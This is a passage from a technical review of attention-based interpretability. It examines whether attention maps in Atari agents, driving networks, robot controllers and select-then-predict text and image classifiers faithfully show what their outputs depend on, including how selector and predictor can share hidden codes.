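In the game-by-game comparison, the attention network scored higher on 26 games, lower on 26 and the same on five, so its higher median doesn't mean that attention helped on most games. The networks without attention also had a deeper convolutional part, so we can't attribute every difference to the bottleneck. A network forced to process the screen through attention can clearly play well, but the constraint may have made a few games unlearnable.

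### Did the actions depend on what the maps highlighted?

Most of the maps look sensible. They highlight the player, enemies and the score, and in Ms. Pacman they run along the paths ahead. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention stay on either side of the player's ship, and when a bullet crosses one of them, the ship moves the other way. These explanations are plausible, but that doesn't establish whether they are faithful.

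Mott and colleagues added a fish to the Seaquest screen at a place and time where fish never appeared during training. They changed only the pixels the network received, not the game itself, so the submarine couldn't hit the fish. The attention moved to the fish, and the submarine approached it, fired and turned away. The fish was still there, so the submarine turned back and fired again. This result is more informative than it would be in a network with a bypass, because the bottleneck lets information about the fish reach the LSTM only through the weighted sums. But it is a single example, and it doesn't show that the weight on the fish's own position was necessary for this behavior.

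Mott and colleagues also compared the attention maps with a measure of saliency that doesn't use attention weights. It blurs a small part of the screen and records how much the action probabilities or the estimate of future reward change. In Ms. Pacman, one attention map matched the places where blurring affected the action well, and another matched those where it affected the estimate. This is good evidence because the test changes the input and measures the effect on the output, although they judged the match by eye. They also blurred only the last frame of a sequence, so the test can miss reliance on something already in the network's memory.

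In a third test, Mott and colleagues checked whether the network was using information from the dark parts of its maps. In each map, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest to zero and scaled up the rest so that they summed to one again. They then had the network play 15 games with and without this change.

| Game | Score without the small weights, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
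| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

The researchers conclude that forcing the networks to use attention didn't make them play worse. The results are consistent with this, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman they are also consistent with a one-fifth drop in performance.

How much weight the test removes depends on the map. If one position has a weight of 0.1 and a hundred others have 0.009 each, it removes 90% of the weight. If all 540 positions have similar weights, it removes nothing. Some of the maps were sharply peaked and others diffuse, so the test is more informative for some than for others. It also doesn't distinguish network A from network B in the earlier example, because removing the large weights from network B would be as harmless as removing the small ones. The test is therefore good evidence that the network can do without the positions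 with small weights, but not that it needs the positions with large ones.

### What is in the vector at a bright position?

Even if the network needs the bright positions, their vectors may describe other parts of the screen. The convolutional layers compute each position's vector from a patch of 20 by 20 pixels. At every step, the recurrent layer combines each position with its neighbours and stores the result, so information can move one position further. It could cross all 27 rows in 26 steps, which is 104 frames, or less than two seconds. Recurrent text encoders have the same problem, except that here the information also needs time to spread. In the fish experiment, the attention went to an object's own position, which suggests that this position remained a good source of information about the object in practice.

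Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, criticise the same maps because the highlights miss the objects they seem to mark. In Space Invaders, the highlights for the enemies were too far left in two maps, too high in one and too low in the other. Pham and Cangelosi blame the overlapping windows of ordinary convolutional layers, which let several positions describe the same object. The first layers of their own network use windows that don't overlap, so each vector describes only its own patch of the screen. The network multiplies each vector by its attention weight, then passes the result to ordinary convolutional layers.

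Their network learned the 57 games about as well as one without attention. Its mean score was 944%, compared with 922%, and its median was 157%, compared with 140%. (The paper swaps the labels for mean and median, almost certainly by mistake.) Leaving out the later convolutional layers lowered both figures slightly, to 896% and 134%. The design makes it much clearer what each vector describes. But the later layers receive the whole grid rather than a sum, so they could amplify positions that look dark on the map. The evidence that the maps are easier to interpret is also visual, and Pham and Cangelosi acknowledge that there is no standard measure of interpretability.

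An attention map can also be too diffuse to be useful. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues point out that even a small diffuse patch can correspond to almost every pixel of the screen when attention comes after several convolutional layers. In a 2019 project at AI Safety Camp, they added the map's entropy, a measure of how spread out the weights are, to the loss. With a suitable setting, this penalty made the maps on several Atari games noticeably sharper with hardly any loss of score. Because sharpness is so easy to train for directly, it is poor evidence of faithfulness. The same penalty would also sharpen the map of a network that barely used its attention weights.

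### Passing on positions and nothing else

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) introduced a much stricter bottleneck. Its network, AttentionAgent, divides the screen into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels. For each patch, a softmax assigns weights that sum to one across all the patches, and the network selects the ten patches with the highest total weight. It then passes only their coordinates, 20 numbers, to a small LSTM that chooses the action.

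The network doesn't compute a weighted sum of value vectors, so later layers can't amplify a patch that it didn't select. The LSTM doesn't receive the content of the selected patches either. That content only affects which patches the network selects, and this choice is the LSTM's only source of information about the screen. Gradients can't pass through this kind of selection, so Tang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many sets of parameters and builds on the most successful ones.

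AttentionAgent scored 914 on a car-racing game and 1,125 on a game of dodging fireballs. The best of the other networks they compared it with scored 906 and 1,092. It has 3,667 parameters, while that competitor has over 4.7 million. Forced attention therefore cost nothing on these two fairly simple games. It also helped when Tang and colleagues changed the look of the racing game without retraining the networks:

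| Network | Original game | Changed colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model (first learns to compress the screen) | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| PPO (a common training method) | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Large network trained by a genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |

AttentionAgent was the only one to do well under all three changes, although two of the others also handled the blob. Tang and colleagues note that they chose changes that suit attention-based methods, since the changes didn't alter the objects that matter.

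The driving network failed when the scene changed more. When the researchers added a fake lane beside the road, the network selected patches on the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with a video of a cat, the network selected patches on the cat. With random noise as the background, it selected only patches of noise, and its average score dropped to −58.

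They then trained new networks on the noisy version from the start. These networks got round the track, but all the patches they selected were still on the noise. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that the network estimated where the lane was from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen. The average score was 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. This fits their explanation, because more patches mark the edges of the empty space more precisely, but the scores varied a lot from one drive to the next.

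In this case, the attention map is a complete record of what the controller received, but it is still easy to misread. A person looking at it would conclude that the network ignored the road, when the network probably found the road by the lack of highlights on it.

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, Pinto and Tavares (2025) narrow the selection further. They first divide the screen into regions of uniform colour and describe each with 11 numbers, such as its size and shape. The network then selects one region and passes on only the coordinates of its centre. On the same two games, it used 62% fewer parameters than a retrained AttentionAgent and performed as well or better.

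Two numbers per frame are enough because evolution produces what Pinto and Tavares call an "implicit 'agreement'" between the two parts of the network. If the selected region is always grass, the controller can treat every pair of coordinates as the position of grass. The map shows which region the network selected, but one has to study the controller to learn how it uses that position.

### Cars whose attention maps needed filtering

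Attention has had a mixed record in driving networks. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to predict a human driver's steering from a camera behind the windscreen. The network computes a softmax over 200 positions and multiplies the vector at each position by its weight. It then joins the weighted vectors into one long vector instead of adding them up, which Kim and Canny found significantly more accurate.

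Using a long vector instead of a sum improves accuracy but makes the attention map less reliable, because the next layer then has separate parameters for each position. If a position's weight is always 0.01, these parameters can cancel it by multiplying by 100. They can't fully cancel a weight that changes from frame to frame, so changes in the map are more informative than its average brightness. The network also has a small bypass around attention through the LSTM's starting state, as Xu and colleagues' captioning network does.

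Attention made little difference to accuracy. The average steering errors on three sets of recordings are below. The range covers three strengths of a penalty that spreads out attention.

| Recordings | Same network without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.58° | 2.44–2.56° |
| Hyundai research centre | 1.57° | 1.18–1.25° |
| Udacity | 4.15° | 4.15–4.19° |

Kim and Canny tested the attention maps by grouping the bright areas into blobs, blacking out each blob in the camera image and checking whether the prediction got worse. They found no real effect for 62% of the blobs in the Comma.ai recordings and 58% in the Hyundai recordings. They explain that attention has to pick out everything that might matter, and later layers then select what does. For example, the network may put weight on bushes because road signs often stand in such places.

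This is some of the clearest evidence that a network can put a lot of attention on things that don't affect its output. The exact percentages are less certain, because blacking out one blob at a time can make two lane markings both look irrelevant if either is enough to steer by. A black patch may also disturb the prediction just because it is unusual on a road. The filter checks only the bright areas, so it can remove false highlights but can't find anything important that the map left dark.

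### Waymo's bottleneck and its bypass

Kim and Bansal found that simply adding attention to Waymo's driving network, ChauffeurNet, made its predictions less accurate. The network predicts the car's next ten positions from a drawing of the scene viewed from above, rather than from camera images. The drawing shows the road, traffic lights and other road users in separate layers. Kim and Bansal first multiplied the vector at each of 2,500 grid positions by an attention weight and passed on the whole grid. The resulting attention maps were diffuse, highlighting everything that might matter.

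A plausible reason for the diffuse maps is that lowering a position's weight does little to help the network in this design. Every position keeps its own place in the grid, so irrelevant ones needn't interfere with the rest. If all the weights are about equal, the next layer can scale everything back up.

Their Attentional Bottleneck instead combines all the positions into a single vector:

z = g(a_1 f_1, p_1) + … + g(a_n f_n, p_n)

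Here f_i is the vector at position i, a_i is its attention weight, p_i is a code for its place in the scene, and g is a small network that processes every position in the same way. Irrelevant positions now add clutter to z, so training tends to suppress them. The attention maps became much sparser, and the predictions were slightly more accurate than those of the original ChauffeurNet, whereas plain attention had hurt performance.

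Kim and Bansal couldn't force everything through the attention bottleneck. When they tried to include dense information such as the layout of the lanes, either the attention maps became diffuse or the predictions got worse. So they gave the part of the network that plans the car's path a second, unweighted copy of this information. The planner can therefore bypass attention when it uses information about the road, but not when it uses information about other road users.

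The map therefore can't show how much the planned path depended on the road layout. Even if the map highlights only a parked van as the car follows a bend, the network may still have used the bend to plan the path, through its other branch.

The small network g raises a further problem, because it processes each vector after the weighting. Suppose f_i is just the number 1 at two positions with weights of 0.9 and 0.01, and g multiplies its input by 100 but caps the result at 1. Even a very small network can compute this function. Both positions then contribute exactly 1 to z, although one is 90 times as bright on the map. g can also return zero for a position with a large weight.

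A weight of exactly zero would remove a position's content, but a softmax never produces one. Nothing in the design prevents the network from reversing its weights in this way, though Kim and Bansal's results don't suggest that it did. Applying g to f_i before multiplying by the weight would prevent it. Removing small weights, as Mott and colleagues did, would show whether the trained network reverses them.

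The vectors may also describe more than their own positions, as in the Atari networks, because each one draws on a large area of the scene. In a version without the position code, attention often fell on the empty space between objects. This would make sense if the vectors there contained information about the objects on either side. Adding the code made the maps sparser and aligned them better with the objects, but slightly reduced accuracy. Kim and Bansal acknowledge "some tension" between the two aims.

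To test the attention maps, the researchers changed the scene. When they deleted the vehicles ahead, attention moved to a stop sign, and when they changed a red light to green, it moved to the vehicles ahead. These reactions are sensible and show that the map depends on the scene, but they don't show that the planned path depends on the map.

They also report failures, such as maps that gave too little weight to oncoming lanes at junctions. One possible explanation is that the network didn't take the lanes into account, and the other is that it did but the map doesn't show it. The bypass is an obvious way for the second to happen, because it can carry the layout of the lanes to the planner without any attention weight. The difference matters a great deal to a passenger, but the map can't show which explanation is right.

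### Masking the image before the network processes it

One way to stop an encoder from mixing positions before attention is to apply the attention weights to the image itself. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this as one of the standard ways to build an attention bottleneck. In *TaskSense* (2026), Islam and Huber used it to train simulated robots. Their network divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and multiplies the pixels in each square by a weight between 0 and 1. They added this to DreamerV3, a method in which a network learns to predict its surroundings and practises on its own predictions.

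The weights come entirely from the network's state after the previous step, so unlike the weights in the Atari networks, they can't carry information about the current image. The drawback is that the mask can't react to something unexpected until a step later. If a fish suddenly appeared in a dark square, the network would first have to detect it through the mask.

The encoder could probably undo the mask's dimming, because it receives the mask along with the masked image. Islam and Huber included the mask so that the encoder can distinguish a dark pixel from a bright one that has been dimmed. But a pixel of brightness 0.8 under a weight of 0.05 arrives as 0.04, and the encoder can recover the 0.8 by dividing by 0.05, so a small weight doesn't guarantee a small influence, as with Waymo's design.

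They tested the robots on plain backgrounds and on backgrounds that showed a different video frame at every step. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Plain, with attention | Plain, DreamerV3 | Distracting, with attention | Distracting, DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 865 | 849 | 140 | 125 |
| Cheetah Run | 755 | 885 | 402 | 267 |
| Hopper Hop | 221 | 266 | 2 | 1 |
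| Walker Stand | 977 | 977 | 972 | 966 |
| Walker Walk | 959 | 963 | 894 | 738 |
| Walker Run | 474 | 724 | 531 | 286 |
| Mean | 708 | 777 | 490 | 397 |

On plain backgrounds, the attention network's mean was 9% lower than DreamerV3's, mostly because of Walker Run, though Islam and Huber describe the results as matching. With distracting backgrounds, which gave the network something to ignore, attention raised the mean by 23% and helped at least slightly on every task. Oddly, the attention network did better on Walker Run with distractions than without, which suggests that chance accounts for part of these differences.

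The gain may not come entirely from attending to the right places. During training, the network draws each mask at random from the probabilities it has computed. When Islam and Huber used fixed masks instead, the network did much worse on both tasks where they tried this. They suggest that random masks make the network robust by exposing it to many partial views of the scene. Some of that benefit might remain even if the masks were poorly chosen.

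The maps for Cheetah Run highlight the robot's legs, mainly because of an additional loss that trains the network to infer the robot's action from two successive images. Without this loss, the maps became diffuse. The legs are very useful for inferring the action, whereas a stationary target would be of little use, even if it mattered to the task. Islam and Huber acknowledge that the loss could direct attention to the wrong features when those that reveal the action differ from those that matter to the task. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) instead uses rewards to train attention, by comparing how an agent's gaze affects the outcome of its task. Its map is a single spot described by five numbers.

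## Can a mandatory attention map still misstate the reason?

A mandatory attention map can misstate the reason for an output even if the output depends completely on the weights. Suppose that a text classifier computes its label only from z, and that its encoder does no mixing, so each value vector describes only its own token. The scoring function, however, uses the whole review to set the weights. It puts almost all the weight on a comma if the review is positive and on a full stop if it is negative. The classifier has learned to count a comma as +1, a full stop as −1 and every other token as 0.

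| Review | Weight on the comma | Weight on the full stop | Weight on all other tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I loved it, start to finish." | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| "I hated it, start to finish." | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

Anyone who tests this network by changing its attention weights will conclude that they matter. Swapping the weights of the comma and the full stop in the first review changes the score from 0.95 to −0.95, and uniform weights give a score of 0. Removing the comma from the sum and rescaling the other weights gives −0.25, so the review is classified as negative. Yet the reason for the original verdict is the word "loved", which has a weight of less than 0.03, and not the comma.

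The earlier formula for the effect of a word held the weights fixed. If we let them change, a second group of terms appears:

effect of word i = a_1 × (effect of word i on r_1) + … + a_n × (effect of word i on r_n)
+ r_1 × (effect of word i on a_1) + … + r_n × (effect of word i on a_n)

An attention map shows the weights but not how each word influenced them. When "hated" replaces "loved", every reading stays the same, but the comma's weight falls by 0.95 and the full stop's rises by 0.95. The score therefore changes by −0.95 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −1.9, entirely because the weights changed.

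A leak like this can occur only if the attention score for a position can depend on other parts of the input. If e_i depended only on token i, a small change to that token would affect the output score through the attention weights at a rate proportional to a_i, so a word with almost no weight would have almost no influence. Many real designs let each e_i depend on the whole input. A recurrent encoder does this for text, and Jetley and colleagues' image classifiers can do it through their summary of the whole image.

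Training rewards only the right label, and the classifier can produce it just as well by putting weight on a comma as by putting weight on "loved". The punctuation code is also more practical, because almost every review contains both marks and the classifier has to interpret only those two instead of every word that can express an opinion. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) found that one can train attention maps to mislead people. Such codes may also arise by accident, which is easiest to study in networks whose weights are all either one or zero.

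### Select-then-predict models

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a network for rating reviews into a selector and a predictor:

1. The selector reads the whole text and computes a probability for each word. It then keeps or drops each word at random with that probability.
2. The predictor receives only the words that the selector kept and computes the rating from them.
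3. Training adjusts both parts together to minimise a joint cost.

cost = squared error of the rating + λ_1 × number of selected words + λ_2 × number of switches between selected and unselected words

The λ_1 term keeps the selection short, and the λ_2 term favours phrases over scattered words. The training data has no labels for which words to select. Lei and colleagues describe the method as a kind of attention with random selection. The selection step is mandatory by the path test, since the text can reach the predictor only through it.

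They tested it on beer reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance and smell. About 1,000 test reviews had labels showing which sentences discussed each aspect. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words fell in the right sentences, compared with 80.6% for an ordinary attention network that selected about as many words. For smell, the figures were 95.1% and 88.4%. These results are good, but they don't rule out a punctuation code, because a comma in the right sentence counts as a correct selection.

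### Do the selector and the predictor share a code?

A selector that can work out the label itself can signal it to the predictor without passing on the evidence. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this degeneration. In their example, the selector picks only the first word of a text for one label and only the last word for the other. The predictor then gets every answer right from a single word, but the selection doesn't explain the label.

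To test for this, Yu and colleagues trained the 2016 design to classify beer reviews as positive or negative, with tight limits on how much text it could select. It tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Yu and colleagues think that its two parts had come to use some colour words to signal positive reviews and others to signal negative ones, since most reviews of a beer's appearance begin with its colour. But drinkers may rate dark beers higher, in which case colour would be real, if limited, evidence.

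Their other experiment is more convincing. They gave the selector a label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text, and let it select about eight words per review. They also trained a classifier on the words the selector left out. Accuracy with the full text was 87.1%.

| Selection | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
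| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector that receives the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same selector, with an adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

When the selector had access to the label, the eight words it chose worked almost as well as the full text. Yet removing those words hurt performance less than removing random ones. This is very unlikely with ordinary evidence, because removing very informative words should hurt at least as much as removing random words. The classifier trained on the remaining words might have inferred the label from the positions of the gaps, but that would also mean that the selection encoded the label.

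This selector had the unusual advantage of being given the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that selectors can learn both the answer and the code on their own. They proved that if the input fully determines the label, and there are no more labels than input features, the best solution to the usual training objective selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input itself and encodes the label in its choice of feature.

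Their test on handwritten digits came close to this extreme. Each picture has 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can encode any of 784 messages, far more than the ten needed to identify a digit. The L2X method selected one pixel per picture, and its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits.

Jethani and colleagues trained an independent evaluator to measure how much the selected pixels themselves reveal. It was trained on pictures with about half of the pixels hidden at random, so it couldn't learn any code. They compared L2X with INVASE, another existing method, and with two of their own, REAL-X and BASE-X. REAL-X also trains its predictor on pictures with randomly hidden pixels, while BASE-X uses the same optimisation but trains the selector and predictor together.

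| Method | Training of the predictor | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | with the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | with the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | with the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | on random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The L2X result is about what guessing would give. The evaluator was trained on practically no pictures with a single visible pixel, which may have lowered its score, but one pixel can't reveal much about a digit anyway. The comparison of BASE-X with REAL-X is the most useful, because they differ mainly in whether the predictor could adapt to the selector. The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, since its predictor and the evaluator are trained in the same way. INVASE tended to select similar pixels whatever the digit, so its drop may have another cause.

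In detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, the jointly trained methods' accuracy fell to between 51.7% and 54.0% with the independent evaluator. This is again close to guessing, since about half of the X-rays showed the condition. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections for 50 of the X-rays by whether they were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

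### Codes in text

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for codes in text models by training a new classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For the 2016 design, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on IMDb, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% of the time on AG News, where chance is 25%. For FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, the figures were 54.2% and 35.4%.

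The FRESH results suggest that some of this has an innocent explanation. The verdict in a film review may come in a typical place, for instance, so the position of any good selector's choice would reveal something about the label. The 15-point gap on IMDb is harder to explain this way, though the two models also differ in other respects.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tried to predict the decision from counts of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the selected text. On IMDb, these predictions were right 57.8% of the time for the 2016 design, compared with 51.2% when they used counts from the full review. They acknowledge that being able to predict decisions from the pattern of positions doesn't prove that the predictor used the pattern, and the same caution applies to these counts.

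A more recent case looks much like the example of the first and last words. The network in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) selected whole sentences, and in most cases it degenerated, eventually selecting the first sentence for one class and any other sentence for the other. A stronger network would not obviously prevent this. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) attributes degeneration to a predictor powerful enough to recognise trivial patterns, and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) notes that recent experiments found poor selections in models built on pretrained language models.

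A map full of commas would make a reader suspicious, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe a misleading map that looks plausible. In their made-up example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews, so it chooses a negative label and passes on only "disappointed", which gives the predictor a good reason to label the review negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the output, but a person who saw only the highlighted word would not suspect this.

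In a select-then-predict model, we know exactly which words the predictor received, which is the usual argument for using one. But this doesn't cover what the selector read before choosing those words. If the selector has already classified the review, the selection explains only the last step, not how the selector reached its classification.

### How can one prevent a leak?

A feature can also influence the output by being absent. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes a shop that sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. Many methods replace an unselected feature with zero, so a selector trained to use few features can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a zero means warm. The prediction is then always right, but on warm days the explanation omits temperature, the only feature that determines the output.

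Jethani and colleagues measured a similar effect on artificial data in which one feature determined which group of other features produced the label. The jointly trained methods selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and the dataset. The methods could leave it out because their choice of group already gave the predictor the information it needed. REAL-X selected the feature every time, but on one dataset 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for BASE-X.

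Training the predictor on random selections removes the opportunity to develop a code, but it makes the predictor's job much harder. With only 11 features there are already 2,048 possible selections, and the number doubles with each further feature. Ellinson and colleagues instead train both parts together and replace what the selector hides with random values:

z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j

Here x_j is the value of feature j, m_j is a number between 0 and 1 that the selector computes, and x̂_j is a value of the same feature drawn at random from the data. A hidden temperature now looks like any other temperature, so the predictor can't easily detect the replacement. Likewise, a comma would be a poor signal if random words, commas and full stops filled the gaps around it.

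Ellinson and colleagues can guarantee no leaks only if every m_j is exactly 0 or 1 and the replacements fit the features that remain. In practice they draw each feature separately, which can produce odd combinations such as a hot day with high sales of hot chocolate. A predictor could in principle learn to recognise these combinations, though that is much harder than recognising a zero, and Ellinson and colleagues report no leaks in their experiments. Intermediate values of m_j may leak information more subtly. When m_j is 0.5, averaging two unrelated values with the same variance halves that variance, so unusually moderate values might reveal which features the selector has partly replaced.

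Yu and colleagues used an adversary that is trained to predict the label from the unselected words, and penalised the selector when those predictions were accurate. In their experiment, this reduced accuracy on the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6% and the main accuracy by 1.7 points. The penalty makes the selector less likely to leave evidence out, but doesn't prevent it from including a code along with the evidence.

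*FR* (2022) takes another approach, making the selector and the predictor share one encoder that processes both the full text and the selection. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* credits it with the strongest improvement among several such remedies, but also cites a 2022 argument that some of these remedies aren't guaranteed to prevent degeneration.

### Accurate networks that select the wrong segment

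An attention map can also highlight the wrong part of the input when the scoring function processes only one position at a time. Pandey and Vashisht studied this with a task they call selective dependence classification. Each input is a mosaic of segments. One segment, the foreground, determines the label, and the others are irrelevant background. The training data include the label but not the location of the foreground.

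Their network has two modules. The focus module scores each segment independently, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The classification module receives only the weighted average of the segments, so no information bypasses the attention layer. The basic version also has no encoder. Because the correct attention map is known, they could count how often the foreground received the highest weight.

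In one simulation with three classes, the network reached 100% accuracy but gave the foreground the highest weight in only about 67% of the mosaics. The focus module gave high scores to the foregrounds of two classes and often scored the third class's foreground below the background. The classification module could still identify the third class because its averages looked different from those of the other two. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a similar strategy in text, where a model identifies one class by the absence of evidence for all the others. A better solution existed, with perfect accuracy and a perfect map, but training did not favor it once every answer was right.

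In another simulation, the focus module was too simple to separate foreground from background. The classification module learned to compensate, and accuracy was again 100%, while about 67% of the attention maps were correct.

Pandey and Vashisht also built mosaics of nine small photographs. The foreground was always a car, a plane or a bird, and the background came from seven other categories.

| Attention weights | Accuracy | Foreground has the highest weight |
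|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| Softmax with a penalty on spread-out weights | 94.8% | 80.0% |
| Sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| A single selected segment | 92.1% | 87.6% |

With softmax, the network must have highlighted the wrong photograph but still given the right answer in at least 15% of the mosaics. The foreground may still have had a fair amount of weight in these cases, since about four photographs per mosaic had more than 1% of the weight each. Sparsemax made the maps much better without reducing accuracy, while the penalty made them sharper but no more correct.

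One of their results looks far worse but is hard to believe. On artificial data with three classes, a network that selects a single segment reportedly had an accuracy of 97.3% while picking the foreground only 12.1% of the time. Background segments carry no information about the label, so the network could do little better than guess when it picked one. Its accuracy should be at most about 45%, with 12% from picking the foreground and 33% from guessing. Either one of the reported figures is wrong or the test differed from its description.

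### Weights have no sign

Even if the map highlights the right part of the input, it can't show whether that part counted for or against the output. In network A of the earlier example, the third position lowered the score, although its weight was positive like the others. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The network labelled it negative, and the attention map marked both phrases as if they supported that label.

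To measure how common this is, Liu and colleagues removed the highest-weighted part of each input and checked whether the network's confidence in its answer fell. If the confidence rose instead, they counted a violation. They also tested scores that can be negative, computed by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.

| Explanation | Violations on Yelp | Violations on AG News | Violations on VQA 2.0 |
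|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to show a direction is crucial. The table supports this only in part, because multiplying by the size of the gradient, which adds no sign, helps at least as much as multiplying by the sign alone. Much of the improvement must therefore come from picking a different part of the input as most important.

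A violation also doesn't always mean that the part counted against the answer. Suppose two positions have equal weights and readings of 4 and 6 in favour of the predicted label, so the score is 5. If we remove the first and rescale, the score rises to 6, even though the first position supported the label. Confidence can rise whenever the removed part was less favourable than the rest. So the share of highlighted parts that really opposed the output may be lower than 28% to 40%, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

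### When the classifier is not linear

All the examples with readings at each position so far assumed a linear classifier, which lets us write the score as a sum with one term per position. We can't do this for the many networks that have further layers after the weighted sum.

The problem can arise naturally in multiple-instance learning, where a label belongs to a whole set of items, such as the patches of a tissue slide, and the individual items are unlabelled. The task is usually to distinguish sets with at least one relevant item from sets with none. As Pandey and Vashisht note, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) linked multiple-instance learning to attention. An attention network for this task computes a weight for each patch, adds up the weighted vectors and classifies the sum. The weights are easily read as a map of suspicious tissue.

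A layer after the weighted sum can cap its output, so a tumour patch with a small weight may affect the result as much as one with a large weight, as in the Waymo bottleneck example.

Layers after the sum can also make the output depend on a combination of patches. Suppose two patches have value vectors of 0 and 1 and weights of 0.5 each, and the classifier gives a positive diagnosis only if z is between 0.3 and 0.7. Together the patches give z = 0.5 and a positive diagnosis. Either patch alone gives z = 0 or z = 1, so the diagnosis is negative, and it is also negative if one patch has a weight of 0.9. The positive diagnosis can't sensibly be divided between the two patches, so no attention map could show their separate contributions.

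A flexible classifier can make a correct map unnecessary too. In a third simulation by Pandey and Vashisht, with six classes, the classification module had a hidden layer and learned to distinguish the classes using averages whose weights were still nearly uniform. This left little error to train the focus module, much as when a bypass learns first. The network reached 100% accuracy, but for three of the six classes it put more weight on a background segment than on the foreground.

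Liu and colleagues found that adding nonlinear layers to their text classifiers increased the share of violations for almost every type of explanation they tested, including those that use gradients. A design that scores each position separately and then adds up the scores would keep their contributions separate, but it couldn't represent a diagnosis that depends on two patches together.

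## Which designs tie the attention map more closely to the output?

Each design addresses one way an attention map can misrepresent the reason for an output, and most reduce accuracy somewhat. A few rely on algebra or on withholding part of the input, so the link they create between the map and the output holds for every example. Others only add a penalty during training, so researchers have to check whether the penalty changed what the output depends on or only how the map looks.

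### Keeping each vector close to its own word

A recurrent encoder can put the verdict on a whole review into the vector at "was", and weight on that position then reveals little about the word. Tutek and Šnajder suspect that this happens because training on labels gives the network no reason to preserve individual words. Their main remedy, which they call tying, adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (δ / n) × (‖v_1 − w_1‖² + … + ‖v_n − w_n‖²)

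Here w_i is the embedding of word i (its vector before the encoder adds context), v_i is the value vector the encoder outputs, and δ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried masking, where the encoder guesses randomly hidden words as a second task, and concatenation, which appends w_i to v_i.

The table shows F1 scores in per cent for networks with additive scoring. The numbers in brackets are the changes in score after the trained weights were shuffled.

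| Dataset | Ordinary | Concatenation | Tying | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.7 (−4.7) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| AG News | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.9 (−2.6) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.3 (−28.2) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDb | 88.3 (−13.4) | 88.3 (−14.0) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 92.8 (−22.2) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

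Tying made the output depend much more on the weights and lowered scores by no more than 1.2 points. Concatenation guarantees that every vector contains its own word, but it made a clear difference only on 20 Newsgroups, probably because it leaves the encoder's summary of the context in place for the classifier to use. The attention map is informative only if each position's vector contains little about the other words, and including the position's own word doesn't ensure that.

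Tutek and Šnajder also applied the classifier to each vector separately. On SST, the average probability for a single position was 0.71 in the ordinary network and 0.59 with tying (0.5 is neutral). So tying made the network less like network B, where every position holds a copy of the verdict, and more like network A.

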